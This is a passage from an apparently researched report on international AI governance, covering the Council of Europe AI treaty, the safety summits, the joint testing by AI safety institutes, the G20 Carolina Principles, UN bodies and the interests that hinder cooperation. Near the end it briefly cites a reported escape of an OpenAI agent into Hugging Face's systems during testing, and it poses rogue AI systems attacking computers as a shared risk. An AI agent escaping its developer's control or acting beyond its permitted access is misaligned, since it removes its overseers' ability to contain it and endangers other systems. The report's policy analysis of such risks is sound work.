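Whether the treaty should cover companies remained the most contentious question. The American negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for the public sector, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based on interviews with people involved in the talks. Congress had passed no general AI law, and the president had little power to regulate companies without one. The United States therefore wanted an "opt-in", which would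 leave companies out unless a state chose to include them. The EU wanted an "opt-out", which would include them unless a state chose otherwise. In January 2024 the talks stalled. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (Akin, 2024) reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign if the treaty covered companies.

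The EU mostly gave way. It lost little by doing so, because its own companies would have to follow the AI Act regardless of the treaty, and Hoxtell reports that many European governments cared more about wide membership than about an ambitious text. The final version still requires states to "address" the risks from private companies, but each state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones.

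The dispute over national security was more surprising, because this time the United States wanted the wider treaty. American officials argued for covering security agencies, partly because this would make it harder for countries such as China to join without accepting limits on surveillance. EU governments had just insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and wouldn't give the Commission a mandate to negotiate on it. Under the final text, states don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, but these activities must still respect international law.

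| Subject | Earlier draft or proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Drafts covered them directly | Each state chooses how to address the risks |
| National security | The United States wanted it covered | States may leave it out |
| National defence | Outside the Council of Europe's remit since 1949 | Excluded |
| Research | Civil society groups wanted it covered | Exempt before release, unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law |

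The welfare office's fraud program is therefore covered in every state that joins. If a bank uses similar software to refuse loans, how the treaty applies depends on the country. According to Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record, Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies, while Ukraine has declared that it will take other measures. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act. The treaty covers police officers who use the software to investigate ordinary fraud, but not an intelligence service that uses it against foreign spies.

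Only the concession on companies clearly narrowed the treaty's scope to get more countries to join. The defence exclusion was copied from the Council of Europe's founding statute, and the security exemption came largely from the division of powers between the EU and its member states. The Americans hoped a wider scope would keep some countries out.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

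The concession on companies worked in that all five countries that had threatened to stay out signed. By June 2026, the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States. The EU signed for its 27 members, so the signatures represent 47 countries.

But a signature doesn't bind a country to the treaty's duties, and only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU isn't a member. The treaty therefore needs at least four more, probably including three from the 15 European signatories outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Treaty Database gives no date for this.

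Hoxtell considers American ratification "highly unlikely" under President Trump. It was doubtful even before he returned to office, because it would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* described Senate approval of any major new human rights treaty as hard to imagine. The EU thus gave up automatic coverage of companies to keep the United States involved, though it may never join. The concession also kept Britain, Canada and Japan involved, and they are more likely to ratify.

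Critics think the treaty is too weak to have much effect either way. In Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, Eurasia Group analyst Nick Reiners said the treaty wasn't especially binding because countries can choose how to cover companies. Civil society groups argued that most of AI's danger to human rights comes from systems that companies design and use. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly urged members to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratify it.

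Stoyanova gives the best reason to expect more from the treaty. Courts can give abstract duties specific content, so such duties aren't necessarily weak. The European Court of Human Rights often uses other treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, and it could use this one to decide, for instance, what a welfare office owes someone its software has wrongly accused. That would take years and would affect only countries under the court's authority, which do not include the United States, Canada or Japan.

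The treaty gets grade 2 (common principles), with a note that it will bind its parties once it enters into force. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has done neither. The parties will report on what they have done and meet to discuss it, but nobody will inspect their systems. The treaty fits Downs and colleagues' description of a shallow agreement, because the EU could meet its duties with a law it already had and U.S. negotiators limited American duties to what existing policy allowed.

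The AI treaty's breadth caused some of the trouble. A treaty on AI in courts or welfare offices would hardly have raised the question of what technology companies or intelligence services may do. Another obstacle to ratification is that the treaty would mostly commit a government to limit itself at home, and it offers little that the government couldn't get by passing its own law. By contrast, the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which is also binding and open to countries worldwide, gives American police help from foreign police in obtaining electronic evidence. The US Senate approved that convention in 2006.

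## Summits, the G20, the UN and China's new AI organisation

The Council of Europe gave up much of its treaty's content to keep the United States involved. Most other initiatives on AI in general create no legal duties, so governments can join them without changing their laws. The table lists nine of them by date, graded on the same scale as the earlier cases.

| Initiative | What governments agreed to do | Participants | United States | China | Grade |
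|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Study the risks of frontier models together | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Look for shared thresholds of severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | 2 |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Develop and compare methods of testing models | 9 countries and the EU | Yes | No | 3 |
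| Paris statement, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | About 60 signatories | No | Yes | 2 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Receive expert reports and meet to discuss AI | Open to all UN members | Opposed the panel | Yes | 1 |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Spread the benefits of AI through voluntary projects | 88 countries and organisations at first | Yes | Yes | 2 |
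| World AI Cooperation Organisation, July 2026 | Set up a body for cooperation and training | 29 signatories at first | No | Yes | 1 |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | Encourage innovation and use existing rules where possible | G20 ministers | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Build a common framework for testing frontier models | 9 countries, plus companies | No | No | 2 |

Only three of the nine include both the United States and China, and all three stop at common principles.

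### How the summits moved away from safety

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, it limited attendance to 100 people from 30 countries, mostly countries with more advanced AI. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together to understand the risks. The promise was vague, but it covered a fairly specific subject on which the United States and China had not endorsed a joint text before.

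On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading developers that states should help test new models before release.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would try to identify the point at which a model's abilities pose a severe risk, for example by giving real help to someone making a chemical weapon. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China attended but didn't sign. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, separately promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose severe risks they couldn't keep within limits they set themselves.

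The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no shared thresholds. France had invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to discuss investment, culture and the environment as well as risk. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* compares the event to the annual UN climate conferences. VOV World, a Vietnamese state broadcaster, reported that the final statement's priorities included making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". China and India both signed the statement, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada.

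The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance wanted international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, although the statement contained no rules that could have done the latter. A British spokesperson, quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. The UK did sign narrower Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, which is weak evidence that limiting the subject can help countries agree.

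The size of the Paris summit probably made consensus much harder, as CSIS thinks, but it doesn't explain the American refusal very well, because a smaller meeting would have faced the same American government. President Trump had taken office three weeks before the summit, where Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (Fuelle and Lang, 2025, *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*).

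Fuelle and Lang hoped that the following summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, would bring governments back to testing models. India instead wanted poorer countries to get computing power, training and AI that works in their languages, and safety became one of seven themes. The New Delhi Declaration mostly describes voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools for testing AI, and the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed it. At the summit, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. This was consistent with endorsing the declaration, which sets no rules.

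Some of this widening was reasonable. A country with no frontier developer can contribute little to discussions of how to test frontier models, but it has a strong interest in whether its hospitals and schools can use them. However, each new addition took time from the theme that rivals had agreed on at the first summit.

### The safety institutes and their joint tests

More technical work continued outside the summits. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test frontier models around the time of the Bletchley summit, and several other countries followed. In November 2024 ten members met in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

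Their joint exercises mainly test the institutes' testing methods. Suppose, with invented figures, that Britain's institute finds that a model gives dangerous answers to 4 per cent of a set of questions, while Singapore's finds 9 per cent with the same model and questions. A third country can't rely on either result until someone explains the gap, which might come from a setting on the model, a translation, or the way each institute scored the answers.

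The network has run at least three such exercises:

- In November 2024 members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, on invented answers and on its performance in several languages.
- In early 2025 they tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and human reviewers didn't always agree with the programs that scored the answers.
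- In mid-2025 they tested AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Seemingly minor choices, such as how many attempts an agent gets, could affect the results.

This is patient and useful work, and the only entry in the table with grade 3 (common technical standards or test methods). But no member has to act on a result or keep a model off its market, and the institutes often depend on developers for access.

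The word "safety" has disappeared from much of the network. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, a change that Fuelle and Lang connect with a narrower focus on national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the network itself became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that December. The network's new name describes its work quite accurately, since its joint exercises measure models, and may have made it easier for the United States to stay.

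Cooperation between individual members is still at an early stage. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists sharing information about risks, but says the two governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. If two close allies are still exploring joint testing, it is presumably a long way off among rivals.

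### One Paris text with two names

In November 2026 France returned to AI safety, the subject of the Bletchley summit. Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and they agreed on a text on 9 November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) are the same text under different names. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has both "declaration" and "call" in its title.

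The Canadian, French and Dutch copies are the same document. The only notable difference is that the Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the French and Dutch copies add verification. The Canadian copy probably reproduces a slightly earlier draft.

The lists of signatories differ more. Canada named six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch list of 10 November has nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Sakana may have withdrawn, or the Dutch may have left it out by mistake. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion,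 but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The signatories promised more than governments had at New Delhi. They want common technical standards for evaluating frontier models, a shared public collection of test methods, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down any model they control, including during training.

Suppose Canada's institute finds that a new model can help a beginner attack a power station. Under the Paris text, Canada should publish the findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format and have a quick way to warn France. The text wouldn't give Canada the power to make the developer withdraw the model. The developer supports outside testing only "where appropriate", and it must meet the safety standards that each country's own authorities set or recognise. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the text has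 no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The governments that met in Seoul had at least planned to look for such limits.

The Paris text gets grade 2 for now. It could reach grade 3 if the common standards appear, though the institutes' network, which the signatories name, would probably do much of that work and was already doing it.

More governments signed a narrower text in the same week. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that dozens of countries signed a separate declaration on AI and children. This fits the claim that a narrow subject helps, but the popularity of child protection may have mattered more, since few governments want to explain a refusal to support it.

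The United Arab Emirates also shows how little these groups exclude one another. Within a week of joining the children's declaration, it signed the San Francisco Declaration under Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

### The Carolina Principles

Ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026 and agreed on the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. This text matters most for the claim about scope because the United States, China, Russia and the EU all endorsed sector-specific regulation in it.

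Besides seeking a preference for sector rules, the American hosts planned to press the other participants not to create new bodies to oversee AI, a White House official said before the meeting (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Stan points out that this was an argument about procedure, since a government that wins agreement to create no new rule-making bodies doesn't have to argue about any particular rule. Canada planned to push instead for a balance between innovation and public safety.

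News reports after the meeting suggested that the Americans had succeeded. *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, says the agreed document asks countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. But the document itself, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), has no such clause and doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence". Other governments may have removed the clause during the negotiations, or reporters may have relied on what American officials said they wanted.

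The ministers express a mild preference for sector rules. In one of 24 principles, they aim to "apply existing sector-specific regulatory frameworks to emerging technologies, where appropriate", because existing regulators know their fields and already have enforcement powers. Under the next principle, countries "focus" new regulation on novel considerations. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, quoted remarks prepared for Kratsios in which countries would instead "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". If the remarks reflected an earlier draft, the change weakened the principle, since a government can focus new regulation on novel considerations and still introduce it elsewhere.

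Kratsios gave commercial drones as an example of a technology that needed new rules, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Aviation law had not been written for thousands of delivery flights. European officials could make a similar argument about general-purpose models, which no medical or banking regulator was set up to supervise. The EU could therefore accept the principles without giving up the AI Act, and the United States could present them as an argument against laws like it.

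In a longer statement from the same day, the G20 ministers (2026) described sector-specific approaches as "risk-based", a term the EU also uses for its horizontal law. They referred to building their "own sovereign policy frameworks" and called for voluntary cooperation.

The principles are weak evidence that sector-specific policy helps countries cooperate, because ministers agreed on how each government might regulate at home but didn't agree to regulate any sector together. If India and Germany both left diagnostic software to their medical regulators, as the principles suggest, the two regulators could still demand different tests, reject each other's approvals and never meet. Kratsios told the opening session that adopting the principles didn't mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators, according to the Turkish news report *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke"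 çağrısı* (Gökkoyun, 2026).

Governments may like sector-specific policy because, if existing national regulators can handle AI, there is less need for an international body. Washington was making roughly this argument. The passage closest to real cooperation is about standards. In it, ministers noted that AI could help trading partners compare safety data and avoid repeating each other's tests, but they promised no programme to do this.

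Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "all 20 countries" had agreed, but the G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It also isn't clear that South Africa attended. Menéndez reported in *Cumbre del G20 en Doral* that the United States has left South Africa out of the leaders' summit in December, and the principles were issued only on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

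Whoever attended, it was unusual for China and the United States to support the same text, and doing so did not settle their disputes. In the same week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster called leading American models "distorted" and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful ones. Lutnick said he saw no reason to relax chip controls. According to The Star, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen wanted governments to prepare together for attacks by rogue AI models, and said "it's not easy to agree among so many different countries". The principles do not address such attacks.

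The principles get grade 2. G20 leaders are due to consider them for formal adoption at their summit on 14 and 15 December 2026, at President Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts expect AI to be a major topic. The leaders' endorsement would make the principles more prominent but not binding.

### The United Nations

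The UN has the widest membership of any forum and has so far asked its members for very little. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies for civilian AI. The first is an Independent International Scientific Panel of 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The resolution requires their reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can't recommend laws. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to governments, companies and researchers. The General Assembly scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

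A government that joins both commits itself to reading a report and attending a meeting. The United States still voted against appointing the 40 experts in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, and only Paraguay sided with the United States. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

The two UN bodies get grade 1 (regular talks). A scientific panel can still matter later. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also began by summarising research, and governments have used its reports when negotiating climate treaties. But its early reports appeared when most large emitters were willing to negotiate, whereas the US government has said it doesn't want the UN to govern AI.

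On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres went much further, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing the risks of AI within a year, backed by independent oversight. If governments did this and the overseers could carry out inspections, the framework might reach grade 5. But Guterres can't make governments start, and his term ends on 31 December, so someone else will have to pursue the deadline.

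### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, and for a year no country formally announced that it would join. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Guterres attended the ceremony.

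The United States has not signed, and none of the six countries AsiaOne names belongs to NATO or the EU. Brazil's signature is probably the most valuable to China, because Brazil is a large democracy with close ties to Europe and an AI bill modelled partly on the EU's law.

In November China became the first member to approve the agreement, through the Standing Committee of its parliament. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports 38 founding members, nine more than signed in July. More countries may have joined since then, though the article doesn't explain the difference. The organisation was still preparing to begin work.

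China's new AI organisation aims to help countries benefit from AI, build skills and capacity in the Global South (mostly poorer countries), and promote what China calls fair and reasonable global governance. The Bletchley governments offered hardly any help of the first two kinds. A health ministry that can't afford computing power may gain more from a training programme in Shanghai than from a British test of whether a model can design a pathogen.

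The organisation gets grade 1. Its founding agreement will be binding in that members will belong to an institution with a headquarters and presumably a budget, but the organisation's stated aims include no limits on what members may do with AI. The grade could rise if the organisation writes technical standards that members adopt. China would then have standards with an international label, and the institutes' network would have a competitor.

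### Does wide participation require small promises?

Among these nine initiatives, those that asked more of their participants usually lacked the support of a superpower. The best evidence comes from Bletchley and Seoul, because the texts compared at each summit had the same host, were produced at about the same time and involved most of the same people. At Bletchley, China endorsed the declaration about risk but wasn't part of the testing agreement the next day. In Seoul, it attended the discussion but did not join the statement on thresholds. The comparison is imperfect because the texts that asked for more also raised the security stakes, since tests of frontier models can reveal a country's capabilities.

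The Paris Call is a weaker example than it looks. Only nine countries have signed it, but Macron invited just about 50 participants, and the text is still open to new signatures.

Small promises haven't been enough to bring everyone in, either. The United States rejected both the 2025 Paris statement and the UN panel, though they would have required almost nothing of it. Yet it accepted the New Delhi Declaration and wrote much of the Carolina Principles. One difference is that the panel is a standing body, which only writes reports today but might get more powers later. The United States campaigned against this kind of body before Chapel Hill. China, by contrast, is willing to found an institution, provided the institution is in Shanghai and doesn't restrict China.

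Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to bring international AI standards to the group, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). If Britain put the Paris commitments on testing and incident alerts to the G20, which includes both the United States and China, governments would have to choose between keeping the commitments detailed and keeping all the members in the agreement.

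## The national interests that resist cooperation

Governments often reject AI agreements whose aims they support. Some expect a rival to gain more, or fear the rival will cheat. Others want to protect their companies or laws, or to stay independent of foreign suppliers. These interests are older than AI, but they are much stronger for some uses of AI than for others.

### When a rival gains more

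Suppose an agreement on AI would bring one country a gain of 4 and another a gain of 6. If governments cared only about their own gains, both would sign. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that they also care about the gap, because a partner that grows stronger today may be an enemy later. Grieco wrote this as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

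The value a country puts on an agreement is U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much it minds falling behind. If the country gains 4 and its rival gains 6, U = 4 − k(6 − 4) = 4 − 2k. If k is 0.5, U is 3 and the country signs. If k is more than 2, U is negative and the country refuses, even though the agreement would have made it richer.

Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to be higher between adversaries than between allies, and higher where a state can turn its gains into power. If a program that finds wheat disease in satellite images improves China's harvest more than America's, the American armed forces are no less safe, so k should be low. It should be higher for training compute, because the chips that train the wheat program can also train a model that finds flaws in an enemy's software. A lead may also grow if today's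 model helps to build the next one, so even a small gap could worry a government.

The consultant George Chen made a similar distinction when the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026. He said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with farm trade could build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

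Nobody can observe k directly, so the formula is useful only if something else, such as military value, indicates k in advance. Otherwise, every refusal could be explained by saying that k must have been high.

A country that gains more from an agreement than its rival can close the gap by paying the rival. If one gains 6 and the other gains 4, a payment of 1 leaves both with 5, and the agreement is worth 5 to each no matter how much they care about relative gains. Such payments are harder to arrange for AI than for tariffs because neither side knows how large the gains will be.

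The best-known reply is Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). Grieco's argument works well for two states but weakens quickly as more are added. A simplified version of Snidal's reply applies the same formula to ten states, with W as the average gain of the other nine. If one partner gains 6 and the other eight gain nothing, W is 6 ÷ 9, or about 0.67. Then U = 4 − k(0.67 − 4) = 4 + 3.33k, which is positive for any k. The more this state cares about its position, the more it wants the agreement, which puts it ahead of eight others.

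Snidal's reply, that relative gains matter less when many states are involved, fits medical devices, which many countries make and buy. Canada has little reason to refuse a testing agreement on them just because Japan might gain more. The reply applies less well to frontier models, because the United States and China build most of the leading ones and watch each other closely.

### Military and industrial advantage

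In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told his department to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. Anyone who believes this will see a shared testing period as dangerous because it delays the weapon. But he also told Mitchell (2026), in *Hegseth*, that he wanted both guardrails and "an advantage", and called this a "competing tension". China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that war would become "intelligent", so each government has reason to think the other is preparing for that kind of war.

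Governments pursue their industrial interest through markets and standards. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) states, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". If that is right, a government whose companies are ahead can get the standards it wants through their sales, and a negotiated standard would be a concession. China's 2017 plan for AI aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two countries can't both hold that position, though both could have profitable AI industries.

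Regulators also compete for companies. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game with several moves. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion, and a company that finds the rules too costly can leave the market.

In a hypothetical example, complying with a country's testing rules costs a chatbot company $3 million a year. The company will comply if it earns $10 million a year there, but if it earns only $2 million, it will leave or threaten to leave until the government relents. Five countries of that smaller size could write a common test and accept each other's results, so that the company pays $3 million a year in total to keep earning $10 million across all five. Small countries therefore have a practical interest in cooperating on rules, even if they don't mind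 what happens elsewhere.

Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes worldwide:

- Countries keep different rules and put up with some evasion.
- Governments harmonise their rules, by treaty or mutual recognition for example.
- One large market's rules spread everywhere, as in the Brussels Effect.
- Each country insists on its own regime, and companies build separate products or withdraw.

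Lancieri and colleagues expect something close to what they call "strategic fragmentation", in which governments cooperate selectively where alignment brings real economic benefits. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), the academic article behind their account, predicts that governments with similar interests will form clubs. Pax Silica looks like such a club. The UN vehicle rules fit this prediction less well because China and the United States both voted for a common text, but they meet the condition of real economic benefits, since carmakers stood to save money.

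Their greater worry is that countries will harmonise their rules because companies have persuaded every government to adopt equally weak ones. Grades for depth and participation wouldn't by themselves reveal this, because a treaty could bind many countries to the rules that the largest developers preferred.

### Control over law and data

China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls on those supplying AI to other countries to respect their sovereignty and obey their laws. Few governments would object to this in principle, but it is difficult in practice because laws on AI output reflect a country's political system. Chinese rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only language models free of "ideological dogmas".

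If the United States and China tried to write a common test of whether a chatbot answers accurately, a model that described the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would pass in the United States but break Chinese law. The negotiators could leave out political questions and test only whether the model helps someone make a nerve agent. Sovereignty therefore gives governments a reason to prefer narrow agreements, though these would cover a type of danger and not necessarily a sector. Data is harder to separate in this way, as both countries' restrictions on vehicle and medical data show.

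Concerns about sovereignty also make the United States wary of international bodies, as its conduct at the G20 showed. In the Action Plan, the administration complains that such bodies promote "burdensome regulations" and that Chinese companies try to influence their standards. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) instead supports the UN as the main channel. China gives up little by doing so, because UN resolutions on AI have not constrained domestic law.

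### Fear that others will cheat

A state may refuse a limit on AI even if both sides would gain equally from it. Suppose two countries each gain 4 if both keep a limit on training runs, but a country that keeps it while the other cheats loses 12. If p is the probability that the other side complies, a country that keeps the limit expects to gain 4p − 12(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.75. A government that thinks its rival is 70 per cent likely to comply should therefore stay out.

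Inspection can help even if it does not make the rival more likely to comply. If inspectors catch cheating early enough to reduce the country's loss from 12 to 4, cooperation is worthwhile as long as the chance of compliance is better than even. Koonin argues that AI makes the temptation to cheat unusually strong, so that chance would be low to begin with.

Governments have grounds for this fear. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In its compliance reports, the US State Department still accuses Russia of having such a programme, which Russia denies. American officials who remember this are unlikely to accept an unverified promise about AI training runs.

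China worries about a different kind of unfairness. Before the September 2026 talks, a blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. But the same limit may affect the two countries differently. A cap just above the best American model would let Chinese developers catch up while their rivals waited. A cap just above the best Chinese model would force American companies to stop using products they already had.

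### Dependence on foreign models

Most countries have no frontier developer and use models from American or Chinese companies. They fear that the supplier, or its government, could raise prices, change the model or cut them off. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft said it hadn't stopped serving the court, but the report alarmed European officials, whose own offices relied on Microsoft too.

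Many governments have responded with "sovereign AI" programmes, which pay for domestic models, chips or data centres. India approved about $1.2 billion in 2024, partly to give its developers cheap access to computing power. The EU plans several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. South Korea chose five teams in 2025 to build national models from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped the team led by the internet company Naver, whose model contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

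South Korea's rule on foreign components shows how sovereign AI can work against cooperation, because reusing those components would usually save money. If every country builds its own model, they all pay for much of the same work. But the cost also gives medium-sized countries a reason to share. The EU's computing centres pool money from several governments, none of which could easily afford a frontier model alone.

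These programmes rarely end dependence completely. Most buy Nvidia chips, so a country may own its model but still need an American licence for the chips to train the next one. The American government wants to preserve this dependence. Its Action Plan calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack", from chips to standards, to countries that join an American alliance, and warns that they might otherwise turn to rivals.

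China also wants independence in AI. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for self-reliance, with hardware and software under Chinese control, and said that AI could be an international public good. The two aims are compatible if China shares models that it can build without foreign help. Together, they leave little room for an agreement in which China accepts inspections in exchange for imported chips.

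### Leicht's case for governing deployment

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that countries without a frontier developer can't use their laws to control how American companies build models. The United States treats control over its AI development as a strategic matter and won't let international instruments bind it. The EU could once regulate foreign technology companies without attracting much political attention, but it no longer can. Countries that still try to control how American companies build models may provoke Washington and remain on a "permanent periphery", suffering AI's disruption while earning little from it. Leicht thinks countries without a frontier developer should instead govern how people and companies deploy AI.

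In the mapping study, prohibitions cover what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Four in five of the bodies responsible had mandates that predate general-purpose AI.

But deployment rules come too late to prevent some harms. The study gives the example of a model that can generate sexual images of children. The developer's training data and safety work largely determine whether a model can do this, and someone can then make the images in any country where the model is available. Even a country with a strict ban can't enforce it against everyone who runs a copy at home.

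Leicht is probably right that no medium-sized country can force a frontier developer to retrain a model. Several large markets acting together might have more influence, for the reason the chatbot example showed. The mapping study takes a middle position, arguing that medium-sized countries can't write treaties that constrain the leading laboratories but can build the practical systems to support such treaties, like channels for reporting incidents. If these countries follow Leicht and govern only deployment, they will avoid a quarrel with Washington but will also have less need to work together.

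### What Trump and Xi said in November 2026

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, President Trump rejected global AI regulation and warned that rules could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

The disagreement was much the same in September, when The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Trump wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". His position allows voluntary measures, such as the testing scheme ordered in June.

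Xi's position sounds more cooperative, but it also suits China's interests, because the country that is behind loses less from a limit on the leader. In May, Bessent said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). That may be part of the reason, but China's cyberspace regulator has also warned its own public about "extreme AI loss of control risks", which would be unnecessary if the government only wanted to slow its rival.

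### Where interests point towards cooperation

Grieco's formula can also favour an agreement. If two countries each avoid a loss of 5 by preventing the same disaster, V and W are both 5, so the gap is zero and k doesn't matter. Two countries could face this kind of shared danger from a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, or from an AI system that escapes its developer's control and attacks computers in both countries.

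Mutual interest is a more realistic basis for talks between Washington and Beijing than trust. Brookings and Tsinghua University have led unofficial talks on military AI for seven years. In an interview published by Brookings (2026), a participant named Edelman said these talks took place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research centre, cites the reported escape of an OpenAI agent into Hugging Face's systems during testing as a reason for the two governments to stay in contact. The centre also criticises China for not publishing a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

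### What became of the May protocol

The United States and China held official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, American officials called those talks "candid and constructive". When the governments agreed to resume talks, the newsletter aisafetychina noted that there had been no second round.

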